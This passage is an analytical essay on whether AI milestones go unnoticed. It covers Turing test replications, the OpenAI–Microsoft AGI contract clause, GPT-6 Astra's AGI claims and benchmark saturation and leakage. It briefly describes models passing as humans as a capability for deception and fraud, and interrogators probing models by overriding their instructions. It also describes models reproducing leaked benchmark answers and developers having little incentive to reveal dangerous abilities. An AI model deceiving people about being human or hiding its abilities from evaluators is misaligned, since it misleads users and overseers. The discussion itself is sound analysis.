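Interrogators had only five minutes to divide between two conversations, so Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute replication with 205 new Prolific participants in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version from May 2026. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa had scored 65% with Prolific participants in the five-minute game, so the extra time may have helped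 interrogators a little, but they still could not reliably identify the person.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They brought people into a laboratory, set no time limit, and ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman as a comparison. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. By Turing's criterion, which compares those two rates, the machine failed badly. They suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but in their own data, the length of a game had no significant effect on interrogators' accuracy. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than the ones that passed, and told it to write in formal language, whereas the successful persona used slang.

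A newer model has since passed without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They predicted that the model would fail, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal language and models are trained on less Finnish. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the true accuracy of those who decided could be anywhere from about 35% to 69%. The games also tested the model less thoroughly than their length suggests, because judges asked only about five questions on average.

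Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona prompt, so less of the credit goes to the experimenters. It described a casual young Finn who forgets details and dodges some questions. This suggests that Bergen's comment about models not knowing how to seem human may already be out of date.

On 23 occasions, the Finnish judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They were right twice, undecided 6 times and wrong 15 times, because the colloquial writer was usually the model. The judges knew the language well but had an outdated idea of what a machine could do with it. This is better evidence for the worry about unnoticed thresholds than any complaint about moving goalposts, because underestimating AI led directly to mistakes.

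Expert judges might do better. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the 2025 result because fooling many ordinary people doesn't mean fooling a trained judge. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either. How much participants knew about language models made no consistent difference, so any useful expertise is probably in technique. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is to identify the best judges first and then test chatbots against them. Jones and Bergen also list expert judges as something still to try.

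### Imitation, credulity and hindsight

Many critics say that the test measures imitation and human credulity rather than intelligence. Jones and Bergen's data partly support them. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) covered 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, on tasks that ranged from conversation to describing pictures. Its preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), reported that a system's skill at imitation had little relation to its scores on standard performance measures, and that even simple AI judges did better than human ones.

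Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone cannot explain the result, since a machine has to seem more human than the person it is competing with. But they concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if also told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Bergen now says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making mistakes as people do. He doubts that this is the intelligence Turing had in mind, although Turing did foresee machines making deliberate mistakes.

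Defenders of AI's achievements reply that people make this objection more often now that machines do well, and the timing does look suspicious. Within weeks of the preprint, *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* suggested that the test's historical role was ending and turned to creativity as a core part of what sets human intelligence apart. In May, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argued that the challenge had shifted from humanlike conversation to deeper abilities such as reasoning and abstraction, which Turing had implicitly wanted to test. By the end of October, *Nature* and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, had both run articles on whether to retire the test.

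Even so, the objection is much older than the success. In *Just now, from Sam Altman himself*, Marcus recalls raising it almost a decade earlier, when people were celebrating a previous result, and proposing a "Comprehension Challenge" instead. A New Yorker profile from OpenAI's early years, quoted in Gruber (2023), lists passing the Turing test among the company's longer-term goals, but says that its head, Sam Altman, already believed a true general AI should do more. None of these sources counts how often people raised the objection before and after 2025. Such a count could mislead, because people argue more about a test when a machine has just passed it, even if nobody has changed their mind.

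Chen and colleagues hold that AI already has human-level intelligence, but like the sceptics, they give the Turing test little weight. They sort the evidence into three tiers and, according to Johnson's summary for the University of California, put the test in the lowest, below expert performance and revolutionary discoveries. Pride therefore can't be the only reason for demoting the test, since people who want to give machines full credit have demoted it too.

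### Why so little happened

Well before Jones and Bergen published a rigorous three-party test showing that the threshold had been crossed, Altman, the head of a leading AI company, said that the Turing test had gone "whooshing by". Marcus, a well-known critic, denied this, citing data from the time in which ELIZA had beaten GPT-3.5 and humans were still ahead of every model. That data soon went out of date.

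The phrase reappeared in November 2025 in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which says many at the company found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going" after a milestone people had discussed for decades. The same passage mentions in passing that computers can now "think about hard problems", which is roughly how Turing expected people to talk by 2000.

The news media covered GPT-4.5's pass, but quietly. Scientific American remarked on how little attention it received. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* called the paper striking. The Week filed Rao's (2026) *AI has passed the Turing test*, which covered the paper's journal version, under "Under the Radar".

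People can notice that AI has passed a threshold and still react very little. By 2025 a great many people had chatted with language models, so they learned little from a formal pass and did not have to do anything in response. OpenAI's observation is about the effects of the milestone, and it would be true even if everybody had read the paper. It does suggest that daily life is a poor gauge of what AI can do, since anyone who waited for ordinary routines to change before taking an ability seriously would have missed this one.

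The argument over intelligence tends to hide why the ability to pass as a person matters for safety. A system that can do so in a short chat is useful for fraud and political manipulation, whether or not it thinks. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Temtsin and colleagues, who deny that machines have passed, also suggest using the test as a "red flag" for deception, and say that no established method exists for measuring how well chatbots deceive. A developer could have set a capability threshold for impersonation and used a version of the test to check it. But because people treated the test as a judgment of whether machines think, those who rejected that judgment could easily dismiss the result too.

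Turing outlined the threshold in advance but left the passing score open to dispute. Jones and Bergen, and Segersven and Henttonen, wrote down their criteria before collecting data. The researchers knew the result first, and the public could learn of it from March 2025. Outsiders had unusually good access to the evidence because Jones and Bergen released every transcript and put a version of the game online. However, nobody can repeat the 73% result now that OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5.

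More research followed, along with a debate about retiring the test. No developer or government had tied a safeguard to passing it. The Loebner Prize had offered money for passing, but its last contest was six years before a machine did well enough to have won the silver medal.

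## OpenAI, Microsoft and the claim that AGI has arrived

Unlike the Turing test, AGI had contractual consequences. From July 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights once OpenAI built AGI, so the companies had to agree on what AGI was and who would decide that it had been built. They changed these terms several times, then removed them from the deal in April 2026. About four months later, OpenAI's president told reporters that the AGI era had begun.

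### From the charter to the contract

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is ambiguous because "most" could be measured by jobs or by wages. In an economy with 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $80,000 each, office work makes up 40% of the jobs but 64% of the wages. A system that outperformed every office worker but no manual worker would be AGI only if "most" is measured by wages.

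In the charter, OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. That is close to being a trigger, but nobody can estimate the chance of success without knowing what would count as success, and the charter's only guide to that is the definition above.

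Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence, according to GeekWire. The licence covered what OpenAI's announcement called "pre-AGI technologies", as Willison notes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It runs to 36 pages and defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

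OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". This arrangement fitted the charter's promise to use AGI for everyone's benefit, since it gave the nonprofit a way to keep the most powerful systems from its largest investor. It also meant that OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI, a decision only it could make. Fortune (2025) reported that the arrangement caused tension and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration.

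A later agreement reportedly made a premature declaration much harder. In December 2024, The Information reported that under undisclosed terms from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the earlier definition. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

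The $100 billion came from OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, which limited how much investors could earn. In 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had written that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and probably not "terribly constraining". So under the 2023 terms, OpenAI would have reached AGI at about the point where it could pay its early investors everything they were owed. That threshold protects the investors, but it has little to do with how general or dangerous a system is. A system good enough to break into banks might earn OpenAI nothing, and strong competition could keep profits low however capable the models became. People could also still have argued about whether OpenAI had met the threshold, because it required the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have had to forecast.

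Reports also differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. GeekWire says that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. But a source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI, which would make the clause weaker than commonly believed.

### How AGI left the contract

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on 28 October 2025, when it restructured its business and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give its criteria. It also didn't describe any way for the panel to begin work on its own, so if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it, the procedure would never start.

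One rule in the announcement was easier to measure. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration, it would have to keep its models within limits on computing power. OpenAI said only that these limits were far larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement on 27 April 2026, and this one doesn't mention AGI at all.

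| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
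| Where developers can get OpenAI's models | Mainly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI | Any cloud |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would still have gained from an early declaration, since verification by the panel would have ended its payments to Microsoft. The panel "seemed like a recipe for a nasty lawsuit", according to Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*. OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, in April, the companies made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead, and GeekWire later reported that the companies had removed it.

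By then the people running both companies had become less enthusiastic about the term. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, a couple of months before signing a deal that depended on it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point. This goal is more concrete than the vague threshold of AGI, but its definition is left until OpenAI will have the most reason to want a particular answer. OpenAI's new statement of principles also put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

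OpenAI and Microsoft may have dropped the clause for more ordinary reasons than the difficulty of defining AGI in a contract. They did spend almost seven years on it without publishing a test, despite having money and good lawyers. But sources suggest that OpenAI wanted to buy computing power from Microsoft's rivals more than it wanted whatever AGI would have brought it. Other industries write contracts around vague terms and leave the hard cases to arbitrators. The October panel could have worked that way, although nobody outside the companies could have predicted its decision.

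The contract is a test of the five-step argument because it is a rare case in which a definition of AGI was connected to a trigger. The consequences it set out were about licences and payments, so it offered little reassurance to anyone who feared that the world would take precautions only when "real" AI arrived. The only reference to safety in the October announcement is a promise that Microsoft would use post-AGI models with "appropriate safety guardrails". Removing the clause therefore cancelled no published safeguard, though in October the nonprofit had already lost its power to withhold AGI from Microsoft.

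### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" at a briefing for reporters and said "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

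Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes The New Stack's account of the same briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He was also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, a question whose answer could, a year earlier, have started a legal process worth billions of dollars. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

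Press reports had also loosened the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. This differs from the charter's standard, because a system can be smarter than most people and still be unable to do most jobs, either because it has no hands or because it needs constant supervision. Fortune's 2025 paraphrase had limited the charter's standard to "cognitive" tasks, which would exclude manual work.

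Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, observes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, including the Turing test, several tests that need a robot, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which involves doing human jobs.

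For some of the older tests, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on others. Astra's results on newer benchmarks were uneven. It had almost solved the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results are hard to reconcile with the charter's definition, because a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should presumably find most such tasks easy. However, a score of 41.4% on a set of tasks doesn't mean that a system can do 41.4% of the economy's work.

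The society also included a standard from Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who often disagree about AI. They had proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system that could do at least eight would provide strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus pointed to these tasks when replying to Huang. Because he had committed to them beforehand, it's harder to accuse him of inventing a new requirement to exclude Astra.

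A score of eight out of ten is still a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. Two systems could each pass eight tasks but fail different ones, and a system that passed only three could be dangerous if it was very good at something not on the list. Marcus and Brundage were trying to settle an argument about generality, and their rule is better for that purpose than anything Brockman or Huang offered.

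### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from ARC Prize, an organisation that tries to measure how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. It puts a system in an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions. The system has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

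Such software, called a harness, controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two versions:

- With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7%, and the run cost $26,000.
- With the "Provider Adapter" harness, OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000.

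Working in the standard harness is a little like solving a puzzle while losing your train of thought after every move, with only a notepad to rely on. This harness simplifies comparisons between companies. The other harness is arguably fairer for comparing AI with people, since human players remember what they were thinking. It was also cheaper, presumably because Astra could reuse its earlier reasoning.

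OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score in its opening summary. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the company declared the AGI era "on the strength of" that score. The criticism of the summary is fair, but Brockman hadn't based his claim on any test. The headline also overstates the harness's role, because the same harness would have done little for a model that couldn't reason well. Even the lower score is nearly 150 times GPT-5.5's score from four months earlier.

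The earlier scores matter more for the question of unnoticed thresholds. In July, OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, even though it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's scores tripled after the company changed two settings, so that the model kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. It then completed all six levels of a sample game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

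So for a while, anyone who relied on the leaderboard underestimated a model that was already in use. This happened even though the test was fixed and public, its operators had a sensible reason for treating every model alike, and nobody had changed the standard or refused to believe a result. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for a better score, which in this case led it to find ability that others had missed. With a dangerous ability, a developer would have the opposite incentive, because it gains little from showing that its model is more dangerous than the standard test suggests.

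Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Yet the AGI Society reports that ARC Prize warns that even near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't prove that a system is AGI. This logic is sound if the ability to learn unfamiliar games is only one requirement for AGI. Failing the test then shows that a system is not AGI, while passing shows only that it has met that requirement. A series of such tests can rule out AGI many times but never confirm it, so people who rely on them also need to say in advance which combination of passes would be enough, as Marcus and Brundage did.

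### Definitions that give opposite answers

People can agree about all these results and still disagree about AGI, because they define it by different criteria. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts the main definitions by what counts as an achievement under each. The table combines four of them with a 2023 argument that Musser describes. All the table's verdicts predate Astra.

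| Definition | What it measures | Verdict on language models up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Level of skill and breadth, separately | "Emerging AGI"; no public system had reached "Competent AGI" |
| Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors | Whether a system matches a well-educated adult across the range of human mental abilities | Not AGI, because of serious gaps such as storing long-term memories |
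| François Chollet | How efficiently a system learns new skills | Not AGI; the best competition entry in 2025 scored 24% on an earlier ARC benchmark |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | Breadth | AGI had arrived by 2023 |

Either side can cite DeepMind's scale. Someone who claims that AGI exists can point out that the scale has a level called "Emerging AGI", while a sceptic can answer that "Competent" is the level closest to what people used to mean by AGI.

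Hendrycks and his co-authors used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological classification of human mental abilities. Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, thinks language was the decisive step. He argues that a model has to learn a lot about the world to predict text, and that people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Chen and colleagues made a similar claim in 2026.

A made-up example shows how the same system can pass and fail. Give a well-educated adult 100 points for each of five abilities, and suppose that a model scores as follows:

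| Ability | Model's score |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 180 |
| Mathematics | 170 |
| Writing | 130 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 110 |
| Remembering last week's work | 10 |

The model beats the adult on four of the five abilities and averages 120, so it qualifies as AGI under a definition based on typical performance. It doesn't qualify under a definition that requires it to match the adult on every ability, because its memory is worse. Its score of 110 for learning new skills would impress someone who cares mainly about that ability. An economist couldn't decide from the table, because the answer depends on how many jobs require remembering what happened the week before.

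Better measurements wouldn't settle this. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, such as justice or art, where people who understand the term still disagree because using it also expresses a value judgment. When Aguilera Briones applied several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo an educated adult at many tasks, only the performance-based definition supported it. The exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and one person did all the scoring, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement.

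Agreeing on what AGI means would remove some of the confusion, but people would still disagree about what will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk and about when AGI will come, even if they share a definition.

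### Did the standard rise, fall or stay vague?

Supporters of Brockman's claim can argue that sceptics have raised the standard to keep machines out. Some sceptics do seem to hold Astra to a superhuman standard. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better than they do. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using Astra and said that it only did faster what he could do on his own. But if an AI could do everything an experienced AI researcher can, only faster, most people would say it had reached human level. Goertzel, however, was describing only the work he had given it, and he also thought it lacked a creative spark.

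Agüera y Arcas has noticed the same drift. He told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether the machine has a soul or is conscious.

However, some of the oldest standards, such as Gubrud's 1997 definition and the charter's 2018 definition, were already very demanding. Anyone who says that Astra fails those definitions is using the original standard, written years before the model existed, so the AI effect can't explain that judgment.

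Critics of the industry, such as Hanna and Bender, think the pressure is in the opposite direction, because companies benefit when the term is vague. Siegler thinks Brockman was treating AGI as "a marketing term". September's events fit this view fairly well. Brockman spoke at a product launch, Huang's company sells the chips that such models run on, and neither offered a test that Astra could have failed.

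But a commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, and the companies' interests are less simple than the charge suggests. For years, declaring AGI would have helped OpenAI in its dealings with Microsoft, but OpenAI didn't do it. Announcing AGI can also frighten customers and voters. Siegler thinks the companies have nothing to lose by using the word as marketing, but also says such proclamations won't help with the growing backlash against AI.

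A third explanation is that the vagueness hardly mattered while every definition gave the same answer. This fits Toner's image of a fuzzy cloud and doesn't assume bad motives. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares it to driving, where a rough idea of the destination is enough until you get close. Two people who want to visit different suburbs of Chicago can drive together from Denver for most of a day before they disagree about which exit to take, and neither will have changed their mind about where to go.

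This explanation accounts for most of the dispute over Astra. Agüera y Arcas has used breadth as his standard since 2023, Marcus had his ten tasks, and the charter still has its original wording. Their answers began to differ because AI improved. Vagueness also makes it easy for people to choose the definition that suits them, so the other two explanations can still be true of particular people. The best evidence that someone has done this would be a conflict with their own earlier standard. That evidence is stronger against Brockman than against Marcus, since a "spiritual concept" is very different from the charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

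### Could AGI still arrive unnoticed?

The simplest version of the argument is that AI reaches human level while nearly everyone insists it falls short. That version looks weaker after September 2026. The president of a leading AI company and the head of the leading chipmaker both said publicly that AGI had arrived, and the news media repeated the claim. If they were right, well-informed people noticed immediately.

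But an announcement tells you little if the speaker might have made it anyway. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AGI has arrived, on whatever definition you prefer. Suppose also that a company would announce it 90% of the time if it had arrived and 60% of the time if it had not, since the word attracts attention to a new product. After hearing the announcement, you should raise your estimate only to

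(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

Now suppose that an independent panel has to confirm the claim with a published test, and that such confirmed announcements would occur 70% of the time if AGI had arrived but only 5% of the time if it had not. The same calculation gives a 78% probability that AGI has arrived. The October 2025 agreement might have produced such an announcement if the panel had been competent and had published its criteria. After April 2026, only announcements without independent confirmation were possible.

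Repeated claims make the problem worse. Someone who read in 2023 that AGI was already here, and then saw life go on much as before, had some reason to dismiss similar claims in 2026. A later announcement that is true and important will sound much like the earlier ones. People could then miss the threshold because they had heard about it too often, which is nearly the opposite of what the AI effect is supposed to produce.

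People worried about danger could also spend September arguing about the wrong model. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said it had generated the proof with a more capable internal model, then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society sensibly declined to credit Astra with the other model's work. OpenAI already had a stronger model while the public debated whether Astra was AGI. Outsiders could test Astra, and ARC Prize published both of its scores on launch day, but they couldn't examine the internal model.

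Nobody can therefore say whether AI had crossed this threshold, or who first knew. OpenAI settled on a definition of AGI in 2018 and put nearly the same wording in a contract in 2019, but the only reported figure attached to it was a sum of money. Marcus and Brundage set a more useful standard in advance, but no company had agreed to follow it.

The announcement triggered no contractual or regulatory action. Brockman said that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. The Next Web points out that this review was voluntary and expressly did not authorize the model's release. In the European Union, the Commission could evaluate Astra only after OpenAI had put it on the market, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

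## FrontierMath: what a benchmark shows once scores approach 100%

When OpenAI launched Astra, it advertised a score of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Fourteen months earlier, the best score had been about 5%. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong systems. A saturated benchmark cannot measure further progress, and scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it usually start near zero. Either effect can make it look as if AI has stalled.

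### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish the leading models. It worked with more than 60 mathematicians on 300 unpublished problems, in three tiers from hard undergraduate questions to early doctoral research. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest ones, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

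Models improved faster than that, so in July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project in their own field, then reduced the result to one question whose answer a computer could check.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run code, but it must submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Nobody grades the reasoning, which keeps the scoring objective but lets a model earn the point by spotting a numerical pattern that it can't prove. When Tier 4 came out, AI systems had together solved three of the problems, all by relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified.

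Epoch AI wrote at the time that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. In September 2026, Astra solved the last one that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Astra's exact score was 97.6%. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 it has not made public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41.

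### Wrong answers and leaked ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After mathematicians checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 in Tier 4 and removed 7, reducing the tier from 50 problems to 43. If all 19 had wrong answers on file, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4.

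Another doubt is whether OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, trained its models on some of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* disclosed that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in use, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the shared problems, its models should do better on those than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but it isn't direct evidence about Astra.

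Leaks did help ruin SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public software projects. A model reads the report and the code, then writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

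That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the sound problems would score about 84%, so the leading models, at about 81%, were already close to that limit. Because the test was faulty, the slow rise in scores was not good evidence that AI progress was stalling.

The leaks raised scores. Because the bug reports and their fixes are public, they end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. The 81% score could therefore understate a model's skill because the tests rejected correct fixes, or overstate it because the model had seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended another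 benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

FrontierMath Tier 4 stopped being useful because models could solve its problems, while SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful because nobody could tell what its score meant, a difference that doesn't show on a chart, where both lines flatten near the top.

### The arithmetic of saturation

Even a flawless test flattens. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relationship between ability and score with a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

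score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Suppose that a model's ability rises from 3 to 6:

| Difficulty of the test | Score at ability 3 | Score at ability 6 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 95.3% | 45.3 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 50% | 45.3 |
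| 12 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2 |

The improvement is the same in every row, but it looks like a plateau on the test of difficulty 0 and a leap on the test of difficulty 6. It is almost invisible on the test of difficulty 12, and someone who used only that test would conclude that AI can't do this kind of work at all.

The easy test still provides some information, since the share of wrong answers falls from 4.7% to 0.25%, a nineteenfold drop. But with only 41 questions, that means going from about two wrong answers to usually none, which could easily be luck.

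Running the formula backwards gives the ability that a score implies:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)).

On a test with 41 questions, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the estimated ability by 0.10, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.72, about seven times as much. With all 41 correct, the formula gives infinity, because a perfect score puts no upper limit on ability. By September, the top Tier 4 scores were close to that point. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 90.2% and Astra 97.6%. These scores imply a bigger increase in estimated ability from Fable 5 to Astra than from Sol to Fable 5, but Astra solved only three more problems than Fable 5.

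### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks to follow progress for longer than any one benchmark lasts. Suppose model X scores 50% on an old test and 4.7% on a new one. By the formula, the new test is 3 units harder. If model Y later scores 50% on the new test, it must be 3 units more able than X, even if nobody gave Y the old test.

They estimated the abilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks together, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. They also gave each benchmark its own slope, because scores rise from very low to very high over a smaller range of ability when a test's questions are about equally hard than when their difficulty varies.

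On this scale, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it has doubled again since October 2025. The fit did not use the models' dates or training compute, so the method did not assume the steady rise.

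The scale can detect an acceleration quickly, but it often gives false alarms. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. When they simulated steady progress, however, the method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

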